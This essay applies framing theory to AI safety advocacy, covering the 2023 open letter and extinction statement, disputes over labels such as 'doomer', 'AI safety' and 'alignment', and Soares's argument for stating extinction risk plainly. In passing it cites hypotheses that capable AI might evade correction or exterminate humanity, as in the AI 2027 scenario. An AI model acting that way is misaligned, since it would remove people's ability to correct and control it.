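# How movement labels and frames shape the credibility of AI safety advocacy

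## What frames and labels are, and what makes them credible

AI safety advocacy is organised effort to persuade the public or officials to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The gravest are existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Advocates include researchers, campaigners, charity staff and some employees of AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the movement, repeats a description of its researchers as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who are committed to working on long-term and catastrophic risk, share methods and have overlapping funders. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), an early survey of campaigning by people who work in or on AI, covers public campaigns, private talks with decision-makers, submissions to government inquiries, boycotts and strikes. The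 movement is best known for two public documents from 2023. An open letter in March asked AI laboratories to pause, and a one-sentence statement in May put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thousands of researchers signed on, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and there were also many critics.

People who share this concern agree much less about how to present it. They differ over what to call themselves, which dangers to put first, and how to answer opponents who call them doomers, a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The sociologists Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, call this a frame resonance dispute, a disagreement about "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization". They distinguish it from a frame dispute, in which the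 parties disagree about what reality is, though arguments about AI risk tend to mix the two.

### Frames and the work they do

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that identifies what is wrong, who or what is to blame and what should be done. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1974 about the "schemata of interpretation" people use to make sense of events. From the mid-1980s, David Snow, Robert Benford and others applied it to social movements. In their account, activists pass on existing grievances but also produce and defend meanings, in competition with journalists, officials and opponents.

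Benford and Snow identify three core tasks in how a movement frames an issue. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act.

The open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in March 2023 attempts all three. Its diagnosis is that a race among laboratories is producing ever more powerful systems that not even their makers can reliably control. As a remedy, it asks laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refuse. It tries to motivate readers partly by stressing the size of the danger and partly by reminding them that society has paused other hazardous technologies before, so a pause is achievable.

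An advocate could make any of these choices differently. Someone with the same fear might blame rivalry between states, weak regulation or ignorance of how the systems work. Rivalry suggests a treaty as the remedy, weak regulation suggests a regulator, and ignorance suggests a research budget. Benford and Snow cite some research in which a group's diagnosis narrows the solutions it considers reasonable. They also warn that people who agree about a problem do not necessarily agree about its cause. For instance, many of the Dutch farmers whom organisers had tried to mobilise blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

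In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement names no culprit and proposes no measure, which is presumably why the heads of competing AI companies could sign it. The sociologist Bert Klandermans distinguished consensus mobilisation, which wins agreement, from action mobilisation, which gets people to do something, or moves them "from the balcony to the barricades", in Benford and Snow's phrase. The May statement is almost entirely consensus mobilisation, because it gives the readers it convinces nothing in particular to do.

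To motivate people, activists can appeal to severity (how bad the danger is), urgency (how soon it will arrive), efficacy (whether action can work) and propriety (whether one has a duty to act). These appeals can undercut one another, as in the nuclear disarmament movement, where talk of severity and urgency weakened activists' belief that action could work.

Framing theory applies fairly easily to AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with AI professionals (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023) and topic models of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI. It identifies three recurring contests between frames. The first is over whether AI comes about through deliberate top-down design or through abilities that emerge as developers add computing power. The second is over what an AI system is, on a range from passive tool to humanlike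 mind. The third is over what to do, above all whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Only the third is openly about policy, but the other two affect it. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary tool will probably find it hard to believe that people could lose control of it, however well an advocate words the warning.

### Why some frames appeal and others do not

Resonance is how strongly a frame appeals to its audience. Benford and Snow attribute it to the frame's credibility and salience, and divide each into three parts.

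Credibility depends in part on consistency, the fit among a movement's beliefs, claims and actions. The American anti-abortion group Operation Rescue described its protests as nonviolent while using tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, and one study concluded that this mismatch limited its chances of wider support. AI safety advocacy is vulnerable here because several executives who signed the extinction statement kept building the technology they had warned about, and a listener may reasonably wonder whether they meant it.

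Empirical credibility is how well a frame appears to fit events that the audience can point to. Benford and Snow ask whether people can read something in the world as evidence for a frame's claims, whether or not those claims are true. Chinese students who demanded democracy in 1989 could point to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as a sign that a communist state might change. Members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves in 1997 in the belief that a spacecraft was following a comet. Their frame had enough empirical credibility to move its few adherents but almost none for anyone else. A warning about extinction starts at a disadvantage even if it is true, because the event it describes has never happened, and advocates must persuade people to treat smaller incidents as signs of a larger danger.

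Credibility also depends on who is speaking. Social psychologists have long found that audiences are more easily persuaded by people they consider credible, and that status and knowledge of the subject add to a speaker's credibility. Movements act on this when, for example, disarmament groups put former members of the defence establishment on their platforms. The organisers of the 2023 documents likewise gave prominence to eminent computer scientists.

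A frame's salience depends on how it relates to the audience's own lives. Centrality is how essential the frame's values are to the people it addresses. It is similar to issue salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, but the two can differ. Nearly everyone values survival, yet many of the same people may rank AI well below the cost of living. Fit with experience, which the theory calls experiential commensurability, is whether a frame matches what people have lived through. Feminist appeals to women's equality failed to persuade many Czech women in the 1990s because an unpopular communist state had already imposed paid work on them in the name of equality and left them exhausted by two sets of duties.

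Finally, a frame is more salient when it fits stories people already know, a quality called narrative fidelity. Decades of films about rebellious machines may make the danger of AI easy to picture but also easy to dismiss as science fiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who hold that fiction and culture shape the fear of AI.

The evidence for these relationships is uneven. Benford and Snow introduce most of them with the word "hypothetically", and report little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters to successful mobilisation. Narrative fidelity has the most support, from case studies of movements as different as British abolitionism and American opposition to waste incinerators. The American civil rights movement, however, settled on a frame of rights and integration after internal battles whose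 outcome, according to the sociologist Steve Valocchi, depended on which organisations had funding, the favour of political elites and freedom from repression. A frame's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it resonated better than its rivals.

### Fitting a frame to an audience

Movements can appeal to audiences that don't already share their beliefs. Benford and Snow describe four ways activists align a frame and an audience.

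Bridging links compatible frames that were previously unconnected. For example, West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. An AI safety group would be bridging if it allied itself with an existing campaign against autonomous weapons.

Amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold, often with a slogan. An appeal to keep humans in charge of machines works this way, since it doesn't ask anyone to adopt a new value. Any movement can use amplification, but those with a stigma to overcome especially need it. American white separatists, for example, have used it to recast white supremacy as "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation".

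A movement extends its frame when it goes beyond its primary interests to cover concerns it thinks potential supporters have. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction extends its frame if it starts to campaign on job losses. This can backfire. Studies of several movements found that extension set off internal fights about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the nineteenth-century American labour movement, members extended the frame in a direction their leaders disliked. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, sociologists who studied the West German campaigns, proposed that a frame which covers more problems can reach more groups, but only if people find the connection between the problems plausible.

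Transformation is the most ambitious of the four, because it replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective in the United States tried to overturn myths about rape, and used FBI statistics and social science to make its own explanation of the problem believable. If people think of AI as a tool, persuading them that it could act against its makers' wishes also requires transformation, which a slogan alone is unlikely to achieve.

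### Counterframes and labels

Opponents use counterframes "to rebut, undermine, or neutralize" a movement's version of reality. Activists usually respond by reframing, to limit the damage, but sometimes they anticipate the attack. The Chinese students of 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they asked for reforms and drew on traditional stories of devotion and self-sacrifice. Benford and Snow acknowledge that the literature explains little about who wins such contests. Too often it offers only the tautology that the winners had the more resonant frame.

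The replies to the 2023 documents contained two kinds of counterframe. Some critics said that the signatories were ignoring present humanitarian and environmental harms. This contests the diagnosis, and an advocate can answer it with evidence about the relative size of the dangers. *Measuring the Machine* reports that others accused notable signatories of wanting to "moat out" their competitors for financial gain. That charge is about the signatories, and the warning could be correct even if the charge is true.

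A label can make this second kind of attack in a single word. A label is a name for a group or its cause that members choose or others impose. Unlike a frame, it contains no diagnosis or remedy, though it may call a frame to mind. In *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, Oliver and Johnston give the example of American abortion politics in the 1970s, when the anti-abortion and pro-abortion sides renamed themselves pro-life and pro-choice without having to change their beliefs. The name "pro-life" helped that movement appeal to people who did not share its religious views. The name "pro-choice" let the other movement stress contraception and personal responsibility, with abortion as a backup.

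"Doomer" is a label applied by outsiders. Some researchers in AI ethics used it, along with "X-riskers", for people who signed the 2023 letters. Suppose a researcher argues that developers cannot yet verify whether a highly capable system will follow instructions when nobody is watching. A critic could test the argument's premises. If the critic instead calls the researcher a doomer, without testing the premises, the label offers another explanation of why the researcher believes the conclusion, perhaps a gloomy temperament or membership of a gloomy circle. A listener who accepts that explanation has a reason to discount this argument and the researcher's next one without examining them. In the terms of the theory, the label lowers the speaker's standing without changing how well the claim fits events.

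Longer arguments can work the same way. One speaker catalogued in *Why They Disagree* attributes talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about losing status to machines that may become smarter than they are. *Whose Safety?* draws on the work of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's intellectual roots to the eugenics tradition. Some criticism of this sort is relevant. *Whose Safety?* also makes the substantive complaint that a preoccupation with catastrophe has shaped AI companies' published safety policies, and that discrimination is almost absent from the rules on when those companies must act. And most people cannot check technical claims about AI themselves, so a speaker's financial interests and record are legitimate evidence of how far to trust that speaker. A label is a poor guide because it carries so little of that evidence. Someone who hears only "doomer" learns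 little more than that the critic disapproves.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Whether a frame "works" can be judged by three different results. Recruitment means moving people from agreement to taking part, for example by joining, donating or contacting a representative. Counterframing succeeds when opponents discredit the movement with its audience. Policymaker uptake happens when officials adopt a movement's description of the problem, its proposals or both.

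A frame can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. The March 2023 letter collected thousands of signatures, the least demanding form of participation, but it drew sharp counterframes, and no leading laboratory announced a six-month pause in response. A plainer or angrier letter might have recruited more committed activists and lost some of the scientists whose names impressed officials, while a duller one might have done the reverse. Evidence about a frame's effect on one outcome is therefore not enough to establish its effect on the others.

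*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) found that scholars had studied how movements arise and mobilise far more than what they achieve. Little of the work on consequences was systematic, and most of it dealt with politics and policy.

### Doubts about the theory

Benford (1997), one of the founders of framing research, wrote in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that he and his colleagues had "failed to demonstrate" that frames affect mobilisation at all. They tended to pick a successful movement, look back at what its activists had said, and credit those words with the success. They had hardly any negative cases, in which activists offered a frame and nobody joined. Without such cases, researchers cannot tell whether successful movements had better frames than failed ones, and explaining a movement's success by its frame's "resonance" is circular.

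Benford added that researchers had put their effort into naming frames. He listed several dozen, from a "killer drunk" frame to a "doomsday" frame of his own, and concluded that the term had become a cliché. Researchers also lacked definitions precise enough to test. He recalled the sociologist William Gamson's 1975 standard that a method is sound when one can teach "a conscientious clod" to use it, whereas frame analysis still depended on the analyst's talent.

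Oliver and Johnston raised a different objection in 2000. They argued that many scholars used "frame" as a synonym for ideology and so lost an important distinction. An ideology, in their sense, combines a theory of how society works with values and norms about what to do. People have to learn an ideology through teaching, argument and long contact with others who hold it. Framing theorists, by contrast, mostly take people's beliefs as given and treat activists as marketers who package an issue to suit those beliefs. A good frame may persuade someone that an ideology explains a particular event, but it will not by itself convert anyone to the ideology.

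Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, replied that they had never proposed to abandon the concept of ideology. They agreed that frames and ideologies differ and that scholars need both, and admitted that they had glossed over the relation between them. They see ideologies as a cultural resource: activists build frames from parts of existing belief systems, which limit the frames they can build. They wrote that frames emerge from discussion and dispute among activists and with opponents, and rejected the picture of framing as top-down marketing. An observer can watch this discussion in meetings, they argued, whereas an ideology is harder to observe. They also doubted that ordinary people's values form the coherent systems that the term "ideology" implies.

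The reply refutes the charge that framing theorists wanted to discard ideology, but it does less to answer the point about learning, which bears directly on AI. Concern about extinction from AI usually rests on a chain of reasoning about how capable systems might acquire goals and why people might fail to correct them. If Oliver and Johnston are right, a slogan can remind people of all of that reasoning if they already know it, but it gives everyone else only a bare outline. Better wording would then help people who are already close to agreement much more than people who have never met the argument.

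Later scholars took up the call for comparison. In the best early example, published in 2000, Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They asked which combinations of organisation, tactics, political conditions and framing led to four types of gain, and found six pathways to success. According to Benford and Snow's summary, clear diagnostic or prognostic frames appeared across these pathways more persistently than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three of the six. This supports the view that a movement benefits from stating plainly what is wrong and what would fix it. But six pathways are a lot to extract from 15 organisations, and a group competent enough to produce a clear frame may be competent in other ways that matter more. Benford and Snow concede that a single study of this kind is hardly conclusive.

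The bibliography of *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (2014), a review of the field after more than 25 years, lists later studies of framing's effects. They include work by Lyndi Hewitt and Holly McCammon on how frames affected mobilisation for women's suffrage between 1892 and 1919, and by McCammon and colleagues on the political successes of campaigns to let American women serve on juries. It also lists a chapter by Snow and Catherine Corrigall-Brown on frames that fail to resonate, which Benford had found missing from earlier research. These studies examine framing as one possible cause among others and treat recruitment and political success as separate outcomes. Most research on how people frame AI has not yet studied effects in this way. Anthis and colleagues set out to build theory from their interviews and texts, not to test hypotheses, so their work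 describes the frames in use but doesn't establish which of them change people's behaviour.

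## How people worried about AI came to be called doomers, and what they call themselves

Some people called themselves doomers long before the word was applied to AI. In the mid-2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, the theory that world oil production was about to peak and then decline. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a blogger who signed as "Doctor Doom" describes reading a website that forecast the end of industrial civilisation and billions of deaths. The blogger despaired and "became a doomer". The forums contained fatalists, who saw nothing left to do, and "powerdowners", who hoped to wind society down to an agrarian way of life. Both groups were certain that modern life would end, and they called anyone who doubted it an optimist. The blogger eventually left, and by 2006 was comparing the doomers to a cult.

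People therefore used "doomer" from early on both to describe themselves and to criticize others. Newspapers adopted the critical use. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, quotes a Toronto Star article about the "high priests of the doomer set", who expected the end of cheap oil to resemble a Mad Max film.

Over the next decade people began to use the word more broadly. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the "Doomer" as a man in his twenties who had given up on life, one of a family of caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought the word to a general audience. Some climate scientists who wanted action strongly disliked this outlook. One of them, Michael Mann, said the "doomist framing" of one widely read paper would lead to the same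 inaction as outright denial.

The "doom" in "doomer" came from people worried about AI, who use the term P(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, possibly in a comment from 2009. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People who use the term can give a low estimate, but to outsiders the word "doom" suggests that catastrophe is inevitable.

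In the same year, critics applied "doomer" to people who had signed the two public documents on AI risk. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, attributes the term "AI Doomers" to the movement's rhetorical opponents. He writes that many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, though some have adopted it for lack of anything better. But staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and people in nearby organisations in Berkeley used the term in conversation as a neutral name for a cluster of views.

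### One word for several beliefs

In arguments about AI, "doomer" can mean someone who thinks a catastrophe is plausible enough to act on, or someone who thinks it very probable. In arguments about climate, the word usually means someone who thinks disaster is inevitable and prevention pointless.

Signing the extinction statement of May 2023 requires only the mildest of these beliefs, because the statement doesn't specify how large the risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero.

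If a critic showed that safeguards on advanced AI will probably work, that would seriously weaken Yampolskiy's estimate. It would barely weaken the case for the May statement, because people routinely pay to prevent disasters they consider unlikely. The two positions also support different policies. The head of an AI company can sign the statement and continue building powerful systems, on the theory that careful developers reduce the danger. It is hard to see what could justify continuing if Yampolskiy's 99% estimate is right. A critic who calls both positions "doomer" can rebut Yampolskiy and appear to have rebutted the statement as well.

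Many AI experts fit neither the doomer camp nor the opposing one. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, a coherent position that has no popular name. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

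Outright fatalism seems to be rare among people who worry about AI. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, thought they were moving towards it. He quoted Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, as saying "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. Soares still thought it worth raising the alarm, which a fatalist would presumably not bother to do. A few months later Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, welcomed signs of slower progress with "Thank God we have more time", which makes sense only if he believed people could use that time.

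Ladish was speaking for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article written for MIT Technology Review in December 2025 and based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. It dealt with another meaning of the word, a belief about timing. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had disappointed many users. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better.)

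Several interviewees replied that imminence had never been essential to their case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would deserve a lot of work even if it were possible only within the next 30 years. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the movement's strategy is hopeless, had written months before GPT-5 that its sharpest thinkers were not strongly attached to short timelines, so the interviewees were not just retreating under pressure.

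Some people had, however, made the kind of forecast that Sacks and Krishnan attacked. In April 2025 several researchers had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and then exterminate humanity. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Wong that "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". Such a forecast can be wrong without refuting the argument that these systems would be dangerous whenever they arrived. But an audience that hears both claims from the same people, under one label, may well reject both if the forecast fails.

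### The names advocates chose

According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many so-called doomers would be more likely to call themselves advocates for AI safety. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of AISI, the British government's AI institute, dates the adoption of the term "AI safety" to about 2015. In the author's view, people who feared extinction chose it to make their concern look legitimate by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing.

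Advocates popularised the name "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety". The longer name caught on well enough to cause problems, as when Yarin Gal, a research director at AISI, described his field as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. The term is precise, but a newcomer would need it explained.

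Advocates also tried to divide "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". This grouped bias with self-driving cars as short-term problems, although the researchers who studied them had little to do with one another. It also implied that extinction was a distant problem, which many of the people most worried about it did not believe.

"AI alignment" was a more technical term. MIRI, which had previously spoken of "Friendly AI", worked with Russell to introduce it as a more neutral name. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives its original meaning as matching an AI system's goals to a person's so well that the person can safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers considered this problem silly or unreal until GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could do many useful tasks but didn't reliably follow instructions, and alignment techniques made it usable without special skill.

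The term "AI alignment" then spread well beyond the people who introduced it, and came to mean little more than getting a language model to do what its users want. According to the essay, a company that describes its model as aligned means only that the model seems aligned to the company. Advocates had introduced the term to identify an unsolved danger, but it could now reassure customers. The author's 2021 doctoral thesis had described "AI alignment" as the more specific term for work against existential risk, yet a researcher recently told the same author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

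Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and did more than anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone, stopped using the term "AI safety" because he thought other people had taken it over. He complained that it had come to mean short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, and that he associated with the academic left. In Landau-Taylor's similar account of the whole movement, people with concerns smaller than extinction appropriated "AI safety" for its intellectual authority, the original members switched to "AI alignment" to avoid a public fight, and then that term was appropriated too.

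The history in *"Alignment" and "Safety"* makes the wider use of "AI safety" look less like theft. If advocates deliberately broadened the term to gain respectability, they could hardly expect their new colleagues to use it only for extinction. Some readers of Yudkowsky's complaint also pointed out that the topics he seemed to have in mind were already called AI ethics.

Another objection to the term "AI safety" came from within the movement. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* treats preventing extinction as one part of a larger project to make the long-term future go as well as possible. An AI that did nothing would be safe but would contribute nothing to that project. On this view, advocates should drop the label if it leads people to mistake safety for the final goal.

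Yudkowsky's replacement was "AI notkilleveryoneism", which he hoped nobody could dilute. The term appeared early on in a March post from MIRI (2023) about a neglected "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", and in the title of a May blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023). But Landau-Taylor reports, without surprise, that it failed to catch on even among the people it was supposed to describe.

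The name is hard to dilute, but it has drawbacks. It commits its users to the claim that AI might kill everyone, while some advocates expect a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Others see even more at risk, and in the May post the stakes were "higher than merely killing all humans". The name is also a joke, which makes it awkward for a researcher to put on a grant application or say to a minister.

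"AI safety" has since recovered much of its old meaning, as a shorthand for existential safety that also covers wider concerns. But *"Alignment" and "Safety"* accuses the Trump administration and technology companies of tying the term to "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The paper notes that this led to some rebranding as "AI security".

### Opponents, and critics on another side

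Their opponents also have labels, some of which they chose themselves. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and fear that regulation will stifle it. Some named their movement "effective accelerationism", usually shortened to e/acc, as a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many AI safety advocates came. They call people who want to slow down "decels", short for decelerationists. Field treats "accelerationist", like "doomer", as an example of the name-calling that has made online debate about AI tribal.

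"Decel" refers to a policy and "doomer" to a prediction, and a person can support the policy without making the prediction, or the reverse. An artist who wants to slow AI down to protect jobs may have no opinion on extinction, and some people who fear extinction work at companies that are developing AI as fast as they can.

Advocates and their allies have also used "AI risk denier", which appeared in the headline of a September 2026 magazine article, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). The term resembles "climate denier" and is no fairer than "doomer", because it implies that a person refuses to accept evidence. Field found that the experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, so some of them may not have encountered the arguments. Field's term, "AI risk skepticism", leaves open why a person disagrees.

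On the day that article appeared, another left-leaning American outlet published the opposite complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is the usual complaint in AI ethics, the field most concerned with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Its members, like AI safety advocates, tend to favour regulation, but many think people overstate the speed of AI progress, and some dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam.

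*AI Risks* (2023) described "the AI safety people" as a distinct camp whose ideas sound like science fiction and whose eminent members include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quoted an earlier argument that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". In this account, both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial if people make the right choices.

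That is a fair description of an executive who warns about superintelligence and builds it anyway, but not of a campaigner for a permanent ban, who evidently thinks people can stop its development. Both are called "doomers," so people hold the executive's motives against the campaigner.

AI safety advocates thus have two sets of critics, each of which confuses them with the other. *"Alignment" and "Safety"* imagines a future historian baffled to find that the ethicists think the safety people are the same as the accelerationists, the accelerationists think they are the same as the ethicists, and the safety people want to be friends with everyone. That last claim is generous, given Yudkowsky's remarks about the academic left.

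### Whether to use the word

People close to the movement have argued at length online over whether anyone should say "doomer". The main objection is that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "I am a doomer" will find it much harder to revise their view than someone who says "Given the evidence I have seen, I think this is likely", because changing their mind would mean leaving a group. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so the groups form easily, and each then has a reason to defend its own members. "Rationalist" and "effective altruist" are also identities, but people chose those names for themselves, and the names refer to broad outlooks, whereas an estimate of AI risk is a narrow factual judgement that should change with the evidence.

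Some also object that "doomer" is ambiguous. One person who disliked the word had assumed it meant a P(doom) of 80% or more, then asked people at a party and got several different definitions.

Reclaiming the word "doomer", as other groups have reclaimed insults, would stop it from hurting, but it would not reduce the problem of identity and might make it worse.

People who defend the word "doomer" say that critics need some name for the movement, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme that nobody can discuss without referring to its supporters. One critic complained of being told that "AI safety" was inaccurate, since it now meant a different group, and that "doomer" was rude. This critic chose "doomer" but promised to switch if the movement ever agreed on a name. Landau-Taylor also apologises for being rude and says there is no other clear, short name.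 Others doubt that the choice of word matters much, because social media would divide people into tribes whatever they called each other.

Writers need a name for the movement, but that doesn't justify every use of "doomer". They can usually write "people who think AI could cause human extinction", which makes clear what the argument is about. The lack of an agreed name has also become a weaker excuse. Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025 that the movement's members did not agree on any name, but by the end of that year many of them would apparently have settled for "AI safety advocates", even though it is imprecise.

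None of the proposed substitutes has spread. "AI pessimist" is short and polite, but it also fits Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are scathing about both AI and the doomers, and it covers only one of the beliefs people mean by "doomer". "AI concerned" is vaguer still. Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed labels based on people's estimates of the risk: "AGI risk fractionalists" put it below 2%, the "AGI-wary" at around 2–20%, the "AGI-alarmed" at around 20–80% and the "AGI-grim" above 80%. He suggested separate terms for views about whether and when to build AGI, so that a forecast would no longer imply a policy. This scheme would remove the ambiguity, but people seem unwilling to memorise it. The documentary *The AI Doc* uses "apocaloptimist" in its subtitle, and one viewer's response, Richard (2026), is titled *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*

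Some people who agree with much of what the movement wants say they don't belong to it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus blames "doomers" for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be, by encouraging belief in promises the companies have yet to keep. He also argues that society should work much harder on AI safety, since even 10 to 20 years is not long to prepare. He says he is "not a 'doomer'", though the loosest definition of the word might well include him.

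## The case for stating extinction risk plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks advocates do more damage by softening their warnings than by sounding extreme. In his 2025 MIRI essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged people, especially those in AI policy, to say "what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often".

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had just written a book on this principle, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The title implies a remedy as well as a danger, because a reader who believes it will not want anyone to build superintelligence.

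Two campaign groups take a similar approach. The British nonprofit ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group informs lawmakers of the danger "without mincing words". PauseAI, a volunteer network, wants governments to halt work on the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe.

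### Soares's argument

Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of what people say. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy listeners. He criticizes people who fear that AI will kill everyone but talk about some lesser danger because they expect listeners to receive it better.

He thinks this often misjudges the listener. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They toned down their fears and suggested only that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

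A softened warning also tends to come with a softened remedy. Soares thinks the mismatch between that remedy and what advocates believe makes people suspicious, because they "can often tell when you're being fishy." His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for enforceable regulations. In his telling, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. This undersells it, since the bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Soares asks why supporters who believed that everyone was going to die would propose so little.

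On this account, politicians looked for another motive and found one in regulatory capture, where established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Soares quotes J.D. Vance saying that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents" and Senator Ted Cruz saying that it would put the United States behind China.

Finally, Soares argues that listeners take cues from an advocate's confidence. An advocate who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches listeners that the belief is shameful, while one who treats the threat as obvious and serious makes it easier for them to do the same. He adds that advocates can speak with authority because Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field have said there is a real problem. He suggests asking anyone who is dismissive what they know that these people do not.

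Confidence of this kind could spread. Many officials may worry about extinction in private but assume that their colleagues would laugh at them if they said so, and each one who speaks makes others less afraid to. Miotti describes ControlAI's work as building "common knowledge", so that people who know about the risk also know that others do.

### How strong his evidence is

Soares relies mainly on the praise the book received before publication, and he is candid about how he and Yudkowsky collected it. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people with whom they had only a distant connection, a group that included the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, gave solid endorsements. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most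 people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately.

This is decent evidence that prominent people outside AI will take the risk of extinction seriously when someone gives them a book-length argument, but weaker evidence that bluntness persuades. A book can teach the whole chain of reasoning, which Oliver and Johnston thought people need before they adopt a new outlook, while a speech or a headline cannot. No one sent the same people a milder book, which they might have praised just as warmly. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public, so the authors' courage had not yet spread to the people Soares most wanted to reach.

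The story of SB 1047 is even harder to interpret. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares admits that they each read the same events as support for what they already thought. Cruz and Vance don't settle the matter, since neither had a vote in California. Vance later read *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. When an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem, but a plain account of the danger had evidently not removed Vance's worry about China.

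Readers argued about this in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with rationalists. One reader thought that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, designed openly around the threat of extinction, rather than the same bill with extra restrictions. He recalled thinking at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight.

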